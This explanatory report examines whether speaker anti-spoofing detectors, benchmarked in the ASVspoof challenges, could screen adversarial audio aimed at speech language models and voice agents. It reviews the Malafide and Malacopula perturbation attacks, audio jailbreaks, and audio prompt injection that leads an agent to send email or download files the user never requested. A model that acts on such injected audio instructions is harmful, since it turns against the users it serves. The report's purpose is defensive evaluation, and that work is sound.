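# Can speaker anti-spoofing detectors screen adversarial audio aimed at speech language models?

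## What do anti-spoofing detectors do, and what is adversarial audio?

An anti-spoofing detector estimates whether recorded speech came from a live human or was spoofed, meaning replayed from an earlier recording, synthesised from text or converted from another person's voice. Researchers call the detector a countermeasure and live human speech bona fide. Countermeasures come from voice biometrics, where banks and other services check callers' identities by voice and want to keep impostors out.

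Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has optimised to make a machine-learning model behave as the attacker wants. Its newer targets are speech language models, which take audio as input and answer in text or speech. Companies use these models to build voice agents, which talk with users and can call tools on their behalf, for instance to send an email or change a booking. Hostile audio may therefore affect what a voice agent does as well as what it says, so developers have reason to screen incoming audio. Anti-spoofing detectors are a candidate for this because they already exist and have more than a decade of public benchmarks. Whether they can screen adversarial audio depends on how much it has in common with spoofed audio.

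### Speaker verification and the attacks on it

Automatic speaker verification checks whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be. The real customer first enrols by recording some speech. When a call comes in, a neural network called a speaker encoder turns the enrolment recording and the caller's speech into lists of numbers, or embeddings, which lie close together when the same person is speaking. The system accepts the caller if the similarity between the two embeddings passes a threshold. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical verifier of this kind. Its error rate is about 5% against impostors who speak in their own voices, and much higher against those who send spoofed speech.

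*ASVspoof 2021* (2022) lists four main ways to spoof a verifier. One is impersonation by a human mimic, which takes special expertise and has had the least attention. The other three need only equipment or software. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim into the microphone. Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns any sentence the attacker types into speech that sounds close to the victim's voice. Voice conversion starts from the attacker's own speech and changes the voice while keeping the words. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same challenge, reports that current cloning tools need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, that public toolkits remove the need for expertise, and that human listeners can no longer tell the best results from real recordings.

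The ASVspoof challenges, which provide the benchmarks for this literature, began in 2015 with speech synthesis and voice conversion. The 2017 edition focused on replay, the 2019 edition added speech generated by deep neural networks, and the 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression. The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, uses speech from almost 2,000 speakers recorded on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. It is also the first edition to include adversarial attacks, though these target anti-spoofing detectors and speaker verification systems, not language models.

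One track of ASVspoof 5 tests countermeasures without a speaker verifier, because call centres and social media platforms often have no enrolled voice to compare with. A general-purpose voice agent often lacks one too, so the stand-alone countermeasure is the version its developers could use.

### One recording through a countermeasure

A four-second audio clip sampled 16,000 times a second is stored as a list of 64,000 numbers, each the height of the sound wave at one instant. The first part of the countermeasure, the front end, turns that list into features in which traces of spoofing are easier to find.

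Older front ends use hand-designed features. A common choice is the mel spectrogram, which records how much energy each short, overlapping slice of the clip has in each frequency band, with the bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. Other systems work directly from the waveform. RawNet2, one of the two baseline countermeasures in ASVspoof 5, passes the samples through a fixed bank of 20 filters and six blocks of neural-network layers, then condenses the resulting frames into a single description of the utterance. The other baseline, AASIST, adds layers that relate patterns across time to patterns across frequency.

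The strongest current detectors build on a large pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. These models learn about speech by filling in masked stretches of unlabelled recordings, and designers reuse their internal features to detect spoofing. Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *Spooftral*, say that this approach now dominates spoofing detection. In the open condition of ASVspoof 5, which allowed outside training data, the five best teams each used one of these two models.

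The features then go to a classifier, usually a smaller neural network, which reduces them to one number. Developers train the whole system on recordings labeled "bona fide" or "spoofed", adjusting its weights until the two groups get different scores. By the ASVspoof convention, a higher score means the clip is more likely bona fide. Many teams average the scores of several detectors. Finally, the system accepts the clip if its score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

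The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, not a definition of a human voice. In practice, much of what it learns is the residue of vocoders, the components that turn a synthesiser's internal representation into sound. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this is a problem because neural codecs, which compress audio with a neural network, can leave similar residue in genuine speech. For the challenge, the organisers defined spoofed speech by how it is made, as the output of text-to-speech or voice conversion, but they concede that the definition will have to evolve.

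### Two errors and a threshold

A countermeasure can make two kinds of error. A false rejection blocks harmless audio, and a missed attack lets an attack through. ASVspoof papers treat bona fide speech as the thing to detect, so they call a false rejection a "miss" and a missed attack a "false alarm". Raising the threshold increases the rate of false rejections and reduces the rate of missed attacks. At the threshold where the two rates are equal, their value is called the equal error rate (EER).

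The EER is convenient because it puts a detector's ability to separate two groups into one number. It is a poor guide to deployment, for reasons that the ASVspoof organisers give themselves: an operator has to set the threshold in advance, and the two errors rarely matter equally. For ASVspoof 5 they switched to a detection cost function, or DCF:

DCF = β · P(bona fide rejected) + P(spoof accepted)

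The weight β combines the cost of each error with how often each kind of recording turns up:

β = (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed attack) × (share of bona fide recordings ÷ share of spoofed recordings)

The organisers assumed that one recording in twenty is spoofed and that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false rejection, which gives β = (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 1.90. Because bona fide recordings are nineteen times as common as spoofed ones, a percentage point of false rejections counts almost twice as much as a percentage point of missed attacks.

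A made-up example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose a detector scores recordings from 0 to 100, and evaluators run it on 1,000 bona fide and 1,000 spoofed recordings.

| Threshold | Bona fide rejected | Spoofs accepted | DCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 200 | 0.210 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.118 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.145 |
| 80 | 300 | 5 | 0.575 |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 50, so the EER is 5%. The lowest DCF in the table, called the minDCF, is 0.118, at a threshold of 40. Finding that threshold requires already knowing which recordings are spoofed. Suppose the operator had instead settled on 80 beforehand, because it worked well on an earlier set of recordings. The DCF in use, called the actDCF, would then be 0.575, nearly five times the minimum, even though the detector and its scores are the same. A "detector" that accepts every recording has a DCF of exactly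 1.

Calibration closes this gap. Scores are well calibrated if one can set a suitable threshold before seeing the test data. The standard method is to make each score a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the recording's probability if bona fide and its probability if spoofed. The right threshold then depends only on β. It is −log β, or about −0.64 in ASVspoof 5, so the detector rejects a recording only when its probability if spoofed is at least 1.9 times its probability if bona fide.

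Good separation does not guarantee good calibration, as two entries to the open condition show. Team T45 had the lowest minDCF, but its scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. The official threshold of −0.64 lies below that whole range, so T45's system would accept every recording as genuine. Team T27 had calibrated its scores, and its detection costs stayed low over a wide range of thresholds. When Wang and colleagues converted T45's probabilities to log-odds with a one-line formula, its detection costs fell dramatically. A published EER or minDCF therefore measures how well a detector could do with a well-chosen threshold.

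The value 1.90 is also specific to the challenge, and a product may need a different one. If only one recording in a thousand is an attack and the penalties for each kind of error stay the same, β rises to about 100. On 100,000 such recordings, the detector from the example, set at its 5% EER threshold, would stop 95 of the 100 attacks along with 4,995 harmless recordings, or more than fifty for each attack it catches. A higher penalty for missed attacks, which may be reasonable for an agent that can move money, lowers β, but the detector would still stop the same 4,995 harmless recordings at this threshold.

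### How a speech language model takes in audio

Terminology in this area is loose. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) counts both models trained purely on sequences of speech and models that join a speech encoder to a text language model as spoken language models. For security, it is useful to classify systems by the form speech has when it reaches the language model. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (Yang, Shimizu et al., 2025) does this, sorting systems into those that use text, continuous features or audio tokens.

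In the oldest approach, the text route, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a language model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and a synthesiser speaks it. *AuRA* (2026) calls this cascade practical because it reuses mature recognisers, but describes the transcript as a bottleneck between speech and language. The transcript omits tone of voice and background sound, and recognition errors carry over to the language model. The bottleneck also helps defenders, because every word that can influence the language model passes through it as text. A text filter placed there can check exactly what the model will read.

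Voxtral, an open model from Mistral AI, is an example of a model that uses continuous features. Its audio encoder, derived from the widely used speech recogniser Whisper, turns the recording into a long series of vectors. Encoders of this type typically produce 50 to 100 vectors a second, far more than the number of words spoken in that time, so a set of layers called an adapter shortens the series and maps it into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then continues from those vectors as it would from a typed prompt, and the system produces no text before the answer.

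Weizman and colleagues tested whether traces of spoofing remain in Voxtral's internal features by training a simple classifier on them. On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, the classifier had an EER of 9.75% just after the adapter and 19.09% after the language-model layers. Those layers seem to keep the meaning but reduce the acoustic detail, which is a reason not to expect an unmodified speech language model to detect spoofing by itself.

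Audio tokens are the other direct route. A quantiser replaces each short stretch of sound with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model processes these numbers much as it processes pieces of text. Because the numbers stand for sounds, a filter built to spot dangerous sentences cannot interpret them. Some systems combine tokens with continuous features. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between understanding speech well and keeping the model's inputs and outputs in the same form. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes a security trade-off: tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features preserve those cues but give an attacker more to exploit.

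Some direct models may still transcribe speech internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, and finds that Ultravox is nearly indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaves quite differently. Even where a model has something like a transcript inside it, that transcript is spread over internal activations, and no downstream filter can read it. Similar behaviour on ordinary speech is also weak evidence about speech that someone has altered to produce a discrepancy.

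Commercial products use both arrangements. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes three options. The first is a chained pipeline that produces a transcript as an intermediate step. The second is a single model that takes in audio, reasons and speaks through the company's Realtime interface. The third is GPT-Live, which can process speech and talk at the same time while a separate backend does the reasoning and calls the tools. The guide recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want to inspect the text or run policy checks before the agent responds.

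A developer who chooses the Realtime interface can still ask for a transcript, but a separate recogniser produces it alongside the conversation. The transcript may arrive after the answer has begun, and OpenAI advises treating it as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes an insurance call in which the recogniser produced "I had otoo accident", while the speech model correctly understood that the caller had been in an auto accident. That mismatch was harmless, but an attacker would want one in which the transcript looks innocent and the speech model acts on something else.

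Although no text passes into the model, a text filter can still check a separate transcript of the user's speech, as well as the model's own words as they come out. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*, OpenAI ran a text moderation classifier over transcripts of what users said to GPT-4o, its 2024 voice model, and of what the model said back. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs throughout the conversation that can interrupt a response or end the call. Output checks catch harmful speech better than harmful actions, because a tool call can be harmful without containing any objectionable words.

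### A small change with a chosen effect

An attacker makes adversarial audio by adding a small perturbation δ to an ordinary recording x, called the carrier. The result, x + δ, sounds the same or nearly the same to a listener. It can still change a neural network's output because the output depends on all of the input values at once. Four seconds of audio contain 64,000 values, and tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction. Random noise of the same loudness usually has little effect because its changes don't push the output in a consistent direction.

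Attackers have to search for a δ that works. They may have white-box access, meaning they know the model's parameters, or black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

Adversarial audio predates speech language models. Earlier attacks tried to make speech recognisers produce a wrong transcript or sound classifiers produce a wrong label. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker now has to steer an open-ended response and may not know what else the model will receive along with the audio. Under the paper's definition, the model must show the misbehaviour the attacker chose, whatever the user says or types, and the altered recording must stay sufficiently similar to the carrier.

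Many attacks on speech language models use no optimised perturbation. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort published attacks by whether they target the wording, the manner of speaking, the signal or the model's internal representations; the simplest are harmful requests read aloud. Citing earlier studies, they report that text attacks converted to speech are particularly effective when the system exposes no transcript for inspection.

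Countermeasures learn to judge where a recording came from, whereas audio is adversarial because of what it does to a model. If an attacker adds a perturbation to a live person's voice message, the result falls outside the ASVspoof 5 definition of spoofed speech, because no synthesiser or voice converter made it. A harmless request from someone who cannot speak and uses a text-to-speech device does meet that definition. A countermeasure that made no mistakes at its own task could therefore let the attack through and reject the harmless request. Countermeasures can help against adversarial audio only incidentally, if attackers happen to use synthetic voices or if perturbations happen to leave marks that resemble those of synthesis.

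### Who attacks, and by what route

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The user controls the whole input, including any accompanying text, and has little reason to hide the attack from listeners. In an audio prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides an instruction in audio that somebody else's model will process. Chen and colleagues stress that this attacker is much more constrained, because the third party controls only the recording, cannot see or predict the user's request, and has to avoid alerting a user who may well be listening.

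Jailbreaks and injected instructions also do different damage. A successful jailbreak produces forbidden content, while an injected instruction may request something a safety policy allows an agent to do, such as sending an email or downloading a file, and is harmful because the user never asked for it. Audio makes it easier for a model to mistake an injected instruction for the user's own, because the same channel carries both the user's commands and the material the user wants the model to work on. A filter that looks for dangerous content would be unlikely to flag an injected "forward this message". If a screen blocks a recording by mistake, it may affect a user who only wanted a summary of a meeting.

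Attack audio can reach a model as a file, as a stream or through the air. Users upload files such as recorded conversations, music clips and videos from the web. Some agents also fetch files from web pages or chat messages without being asked. An attacker who tampers with a file beforehand can deliver every sample of the perturbation intact, unless the service converts or compresses the file. A stream arrives over a telephone line or a network call. In an online meeting with an AI assistant, any participant can send attack audio through their own connection. ASVspoof 5 models the telephone case by injecting synthetic speech directly into the line, without a loudspeaker or microphone, although the codecs that compress calls still alter the signal.

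To deliver the audio through the air, an attacker plays it from a loudspeaker in a room where the agent's microphone can pick it up. The loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the background noise all distort the perturbation, making the attack harder. They also leave the kind of trace that replay detectors learn to find. A file or a direct network stream has no such trace, because no loudspeaker played it.

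## How did detectors fare when the ASVspoof challenge added adversarial attacks?

ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, introduced both adversarial attacks and a new source of genuine speech. Apart from the replay sets, every edition from 2015 to 2021 had relied mainly on VCTK, a corpus of people reading aloud in a sound-absorbing room. Detectors could do well on such data by relying on incidental cues, such as the length of the silence before and after the speech, which helped distinguish spoofed recordings from genuine ones in some of the older databases.

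### The test

For the new edition, Wang and colleagues took genuine speech from LibriVox, a collection of public-domain audiobooks that volunteers record at home or in the office. Specialists in speech synthesis then cloned the readers' voices. The organisers trimmed silences and evened out peak volumes in the development and evaluation sets so that detectors could not use either to identify spoofed speech. The evaluation set for stand-alone countermeasures has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones. The spoofed recordings come from sixteen attacks, none of which appears in the training or development data.

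Fifty-three teams took part. Under the closed rules, they could train only on the challenge's own training set, which contains the output of eight text-to-speech systems. The open rules also allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models, as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation speakers.

Nine of the sixteen attacks are ordinary speech synthesis or voice conversion, and seven are adversarial. The adversarial attacks use two tools, Malafide and Malacopula, to filter speech that was already synthetic or converted. Malafide targets the countermeasure and is designed to make spoofed speech pass as bona fide (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, *Malafide*, 2023). Malacopula targets the speaker verifier and is designed to bring spoofed speech closer to the enrolled customer's voice, as the verifier measures it (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, *Malacopula*, 2024). Three of the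 seven attacks use Malafide, three use Malacopula, and one applies both in turn.

Malacopula is a closer analogy than Malafide to adversarial audio aimed at a language model. Its perturbation targets a model other than the countermeasure and was not designed to get past a countermeasure, whereas Malafide attacks the countermeasure directly.

The attackers had no access to the teams' detectors. They built the Malafide filters against AASIST, one of the two baseline countermeasures, and the Malacopula filters against a different speaker encoder from the one in the baseline verifier. Some contributors of ordinary synthetic speech also tuned their systems against substitute detectors and verifiers, and three of them raised the error rates. Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of black-box adversarial training, so the distinction between the nine ordinary attacks and the seven adversarial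 ones is not entirely clear-cut.

Panariello and colleagues had already tested Malafide on the 2019 challenge data. With white-box access, they raised AASIST's EER from 0.7% to as much as 13.9%, and that of RawNet2, the other baseline, from 3.3% to 22.0%. The EER of a third detector, with a wav2vec 2.0 front end, rose from 1.0% to 12.3%. Filters built against one detector worked unevenly on the others. Those built against AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 23.9% but the wav2vec detector's only to 3.6%, and some of them made spoofed speech easier for the wav2vec detector to catch than it was without a filter.

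The wav2vec detector held up even better when paired with a speaker verifier. Their combined error rate stayed at about 1.5% with or without the filter. Panariello and colleagues think this is because a distortion strong enough to fool the more complex detector also spoils the voice match, so the attack fails against the verifier.

### What the filters did to the baseline detectors

Most of the carriers also appear in the evaluation set without a filter, so we can compare the same synthesiser with and without it. The table gives AASIST's EER in percent, from the breakdown Wang and colleagues published with the database. "Compressed" covers eleven conditions, including MP3, telephone codecs and simulated phone calls.

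| Carrier | Filter | Uncompressed, carrier alone | Uncompressed, filtered | Compressed, carrier alone | Compressed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech (A17) | Malafide | 8.3 | 52.2 | 19.2 | 49.1 |
| Text-to-speech (A17) | Malafide and Malacopula | 8.3 | 43.8 | 19.2 | 42.3 |
| Text-to-speech (A22) | Malacopula | 8.1 | 24.1 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Voice conversion (A25) | Malacopula | 9.8 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
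| Voice conversion (A26) | Malacopula | 20.0 | 22.9 | 35.2 | 29.2 |

The Malafide filter raised the EER to near 50%, which means that the detector's scores hardly separated the attacks from genuine speech. If an operator set the threshold to accept nine in ten genuine recordings, the detector would also accept roughly nine in ten of these attacks. The filter also raised RawNet2's EER on uncompressed audio from 14.5% to 53.2%, although the attackers had not built it against RawNet2.

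The other two Malafide attacks used carriers from the development set, so the comparison is rougher. For one, AASIST's EER rose from 7.1% on the carrier to 30.0% on the filtered version, both uncompressed. For the other, adding the filter weakened the attack, and the EER fell from 78.9% to 30.7%. That carrier comes from a crude synthesiser that splices together fragments of the victim's recorded speech, and AASIST scored most of its output as *more* genuine than real recordings.

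Malacopula's effect depended on whether the audio was compressed. Wang and colleagues conclude that, over all conditions combined, it generally failed to raise the countermeasures' EER, with A22 as the one exception. But on uncompressed audio, all three Malacopula attacks were harder to detect than their unfiltered carriers, for both AASIST and RawNet2. Two of the attacks were easier to detect than their carriers only on compressed audio, where the carriers themselves had become much harder to detect. One plausible explanation is that compression removes faint traces of synthesis but leaves the filter's coarser marks, though the organisers did not test this.

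The filter did work against the baseline verifier, the kind of system it was designed to attack. On all conditions together, it raised the verifier's EER from 15.8% to 34.7% for A26 and from 10.0% to 29.3% for A25. So a perturbation built for one speaker encoder transferred to another, and it also disturbed countermeasures it was not designed to affect.

### The teams' results

Most teams beat the baselines, and in the closed condition 27 of them beat AASIST, the stronger of the two. Their systems still had trouble with the same filters. Wang and colleagues found that Malafide substantially raised the minDCF on A17 among the top half of submissions. Malacopula did less harm, whether applied alone to A26 or with Malafide to A17.

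By contrast, the minDCF of the winning closed system, from team T32, improved on both of those Malacopula attacks. The organisers don't explain why. Their summary lists low-pass filtering among the changes T32 made to its training recordings. The filtering might have helped, but other teams also varied their training data, and not all of them benefited.

The hardest attack in the closed condition came from MaryTTS, an old, non-adversarial system that joins pieces of the victim's recorded speech and has troubled detectors since the first challenge. AASIST's EER on it was 60%. Two modern neural synthesisers were the easiest to detect. This makes sense if detectors mostly rely on traces left by vocoders, since MaryTTS doesn't use a neural vocoder and builds its output from real human speech. Perturbed recordings of real people would also lack those traces, so detectors may miss them too.

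Pretrained front ends, allowed under the open rules, substantially lowered the minDCF for text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks, and greatly narrowed the gap between them. Adversarial attacks still tended to have the highest minDCF. MaryTTS was now among the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest was A28, made with a publicly available pretrained version of the synthesiser YourTTS. Its minDCF was 0.33, far below the 1.0 of a detector that accepts everything.

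In the separate track that combined countermeasures with speaker verification, Malafide on A17 was even the easiest adversarial attack to detect under the open rules. That fits the earlier evidence that filters built for AASIST transfer poorly to wav2vec detectors. The attackers aimed at AASIST, while the leading open systems used different front ends and averaged the scores of two to six detectors. The narrower gap therefore does not show how those systems would do against an attacker who had targeted them.

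No system was best on every attack. Some that ranked high on one attack ranked low on another, which Wang and colleagues interpret as overfitting to particular families of attack. The same teams' error rates rose again in later tests on other datasets.

### Compression and neural codecs

The organisers applied each codec to both genuine and spoofed speech, but only in the evaluation set. Detectors had the most difficulty with speech passed through the neural codec Encodec, either alone or after MP3. Conventional codecs at telephone bandwidth were the next hardest, and those at the recordings' full bandwidth were easier.

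On audio encoded with Encodec, the best system under the closed rules had a minDCF of 0.35, and the runner-up had 0.55. Under the open rules, the top three systems were below 0.2, but the median for the better half of submissions was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 in the other conditions.

This matters for a voice agent even when no attacker is involved. Wang and colleagues point out that neural speech enhancement, like neural codecs, may leave vocoder-like marks on a live caller's voice. If a detector relies on such marks, a service that starts using neural compression will have to choose between more false rejections and more missed attacks. The minDCF combines both errors, so we cannot tell from the published figures how much of the increase came from rejecting genuine speakers.

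### Thresholds chosen in advance

All the results above use the EER or the minDCF, which assume a well-chosen threshold. With its uncalibrated scores, T45 performed only as well as a dummy system that accepts everything or rejects everything over much of the range of thresholds that Wang and colleagues examined. Several other leading open systems also had an actDCF close to 1.

The calibrated system, T27, scored 0.2 bits on the cost of log-likelihood ratio, a common measure of calibration and separation where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a coin toss. In the closed condition, too, T32 had the best separation, but T24 had the lowest actDCF.

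Calibration does not change the order of a detector's scores, so it cannot separate attacks from genuine speech when their scores overlap, as they did for AASIST under Malafide. The calibration analysis also pools all sixteen attacks, so T27's good result does not show that a threshold set on ordinary spoofed speech would work for adversarial audio.

### The filter or the synthetic voice?

Before the challenge, Todisco and colleagues had reported that Malacopula attacks were easy to detect. They took speech from thirteen synthesisers and voice converters in the 2019 data, filtered it with Malacopula, and ran AASIST on both versions. AASIST did better on the filtered speech for almost all thirteen, and for two its EER rose very slightly but stayed low.

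They also cautioned that the 2019 data came from a studio, whereas ordinary recordings often contain background or channel noise that resembles Malacopula's distortion. The ASVspoof 5 baseline results partly support this concern. On uncompressed home recordings, AASIST did worse on all three Malacopula attacks than on their carriers. The two experiments also used different synthesisers and training data, so the reversal cannot be attributed entirely to noisier rooms.

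The synthetic carrier accounts for only part of the easy detection in 2019. If the detector had relied only on traces of synthesis, and the filter had left these unchanged, the EER would have stayed the same. Since it fell, the filter must have added something detectable or amplified what was already there. An experiment on spoofed carriers alone cannot tell these apart. The difference matters because a filter applied to a genuine recording might still add a detectable mark, but it would have no vocoder traces to amplify.

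Some evidence suggests that the filter leaves its own mark on the audio. Wang and colleagues ran a model that predicts how human listeners would rate a recording's quality. They applied it to the whole database and treated a low rating as a sign of spoofing. On uncompressed audio, the ratings alone separated the seven adversarial attacks from genuine speech with EERs between 0.03% and 2.5%, while AASIST's EERs on the same attacks ranged from 16% to 52%. Much of the difference in quality came from the filters. For A17, the quality model's EER was 23.0% without Malafide and 1.5% with it. Compression weakened the cue, but the highest EER for any adversarial attack was still only 16%. Wang and colleagues suggest combining quality estimates with conventional countermeasures.

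A quality check might therefore have been a better defence against these attacks than the baseline detectors, but these attacks were unusually easy to catch that way. The attackers had optimised the filters to mislead automatic systems, without regard for how the result sounded, and the organisers noticed the poor quality in casual listening. Someone who hides an instruction in a recording that a user may play has to keep the sound close to the original, which rules out much of the distortion that made Malafide and Malacopula easy to notice.

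### Later scores on the same data

By late 2026, commercial products had much lower EERs than any system from the challenge. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report an EER of 0.14% for their own company's detector on the full evaluation set, compared with 2.59% for T45. They also quote EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four rival products, taken from the Speech DF Arena, an academic leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't document which part of the evaluation data it uses, so the ranking among these products is only a rough guide.

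The vendor reports that ARCAS caught between 99.95% and 100% of the recordings from each adversarial attack. YourTTS was again the hardest attack to detect overall, at 99.58%, and accounted for nearly half of the 302 spoofed recordings that the detector missed. Detection rose from 99.93% to 99.99% when Malacopula was added to either of the two voice-conversion attacks. ARCAS performed worst on the two neural-codec conditions and on low-bandwidth Opus, a codec common in internet calls, but no condition had an EER above 0.35%.

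These figures are strong evidence that the attacks in ASVspoof 5 can be detected in principle, but weaker evidence about security. The evaluation labels are now public, and a commercial developer does not have to follow the challenge's rules on training data. More importantly, attackers built these filters against AASIST before the challenge. Selvarajan and colleagues state that they did not assess adaptive attacks or calibration, so a near-perfect score shows only that ARCAS recognises a fixed set of old attacks aimed at a different detector.

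Not all academic systems handle adversarial attacks well. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to tell enrolled speakers, other speakers and spoofed speech apart. Its detection cost was 0.13 on SpoofCeleb, a dataset of celebrity voices and synthetic imitations, and 0.60 on ASVspoof 5, slightly worse than the existing systems it was compared with. The attacks it still confused with other classes were MaryTTS and six of the seven adversarial attacks.

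A pretrained wav2vec front end lowered the cost on ASVspoof 5 to 0.45, which is consistent with the open-condition results. The comparison with ARCAS is loose because Tan and colleagues' system also had to verify the speaker, the task Malacopula interferes with. They trained the model on 12,000 trials and gave it two seconds of audio at a time. Even so, their result shows that these attacks remain hard for a research system of ordinary size two years after the challenge.

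### Perturbations on genuine speech

The ASVspoof 5 database contains genuine speech, spoofed speech and spoofed speech with an adversarial filter, but no genuine speech with an adversarial filter. A real voice message or meeting recording with an adversarial perturbation added would belong to that missing group. Under the challenge's definition of spoofing, a detector would have been scored as correct for accepting such recordings.

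Common training methods may push detectors further in this direction. Most of the top teams added noise, echo or compression to their training recordings so that their systems would learn to ignore these changes. Several used RawBoost, a tool that simulates distortions with the same general type of signal model as Malacopula. Detectors trained this way learn to classify distorted human speech as human, which is correct for anti-spoofing but wrong for a screen that should catch tampered recordings of real people.

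The trouble with neural codecs, by contrast, suggests that some processing can make genuine speech look spoofed. Selvarajan and colleagues found a related effect on PartialEdit, a dataset of real recordings in which a neural editor has replaced a single word. ARCAS caught 31% to 37% of these edits, depending on the editor, but caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec. The detector evidently responds to artefacts spread across the recording, and an adversarial perturbation can also extend across a whole recording. It is unclear whether such a perturbation would resemble a codec's artefacts closely enough to trigger a detector, and one that did respond to it might also reject many harmless compressed files.

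Detection could also depend on the attack's target. Malacopula has to change who the speaker appears to be, whereas a perturbation aimed at a speech language model has to change the model's response. These tasks may require different changes to the sound, and even filters with the same purpose left AASIST and the wav2vec detector with very different error rates. A direct test would perturb genuine recordings to steer a speech language model and compare how often a countermeasure rejects them before and after.

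## How well do detectors cope with speech and attacks unlike their training data?

After ASVspoof 5, the organisers checked whether its results held on other data. They asked the five leading teams in the open condition to score recordings from older ASVspoof editions and from In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians taken from social networks and video platforms. Four teams agreed and used the systems they had entered. Wang and colleagues gave them 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings from each dataset. The table shows the EERs in percent.

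| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

Outside ASVspoof 5, every EER was above 10% except T43's on In-the-Wild. The other datasets are all older than ASVspoof 5, so better voice cloning cannot explain the increase. But T43 also had the highest EERs on the 2019 data and the transmitted 2021 data, so a good result on one unfamiliar dataset does not reliably predict a good result on another. With an EER of 15%, a service using the equal-error threshold would block about one harmless recording in seven.

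### From In-the-Wild to the benchmarks of 2026

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the In-the-Wild dataset and used it to test detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. Their EERs rose by roughly 200 to 1,000 percent, often to the level of random guessing. Müller and colleagues then retrained their best model, a version of RawNet2, on the whole 2019 database, including the part normally kept for evaluation. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1%, no better than before. They thought this plausible because every part of that database draws on the same VCTK recordings.

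Detectors with pretrained front ends have since done much better on In-the-Wild. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested AASIST with XLSR, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, as its front end. This detector had an EER of 7.25% on In-the-Wild when trained on the same 2019 data, and 2.62% when trained on SpeechFake, which has more varied speakers and languages.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, ML-ITW, is much harder. It has 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. None of the eleven published detectors they tested had an EER below 40%, and the XLSR detector was close to guessing at 49.4%. They also trained the XLSR design on each of eight datasets. Even the best of these, SpoofCeleb, gave an EER of 27.65%.

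There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Two of the eleven detectors did badly even on ASVspoof 2019, so their failure on ML-ITW is not informative. Li and colleagues labelled some clips as fake because the content was plainly out of character for the speaker, although they checked these against reliable sources and dropped doubtful cases. Some languages have few clips, which may be why one detector had an EER of 1% on Hebrew and 80% on French. Still, all nine remaining detectors failed on ML-ITW, including several designs that are nearly perfect on the 2019 data.

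*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (January 2026) reported that the common benchmarks contained no speech from the newest generators of 2024 and 2025. Two challenges held later in 2026 have largely filled this gap.

*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 102,726 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Vietnamese and two regional varieties. The fake speech came from ten recent text-to-speech systems, half of them commercial. The organisers passed both genuine and fake speech through a simulated media pipeline, which could trim silences, add echo or music, compress the file or drop short stretches of sound. A publicly available detector with a wav2vec front end, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an equal error rate (EER) of 42.6%. Participants could train on almost any public data, and the three best teams reached EERs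 of 5.10%, 5.67% and 8.04%.

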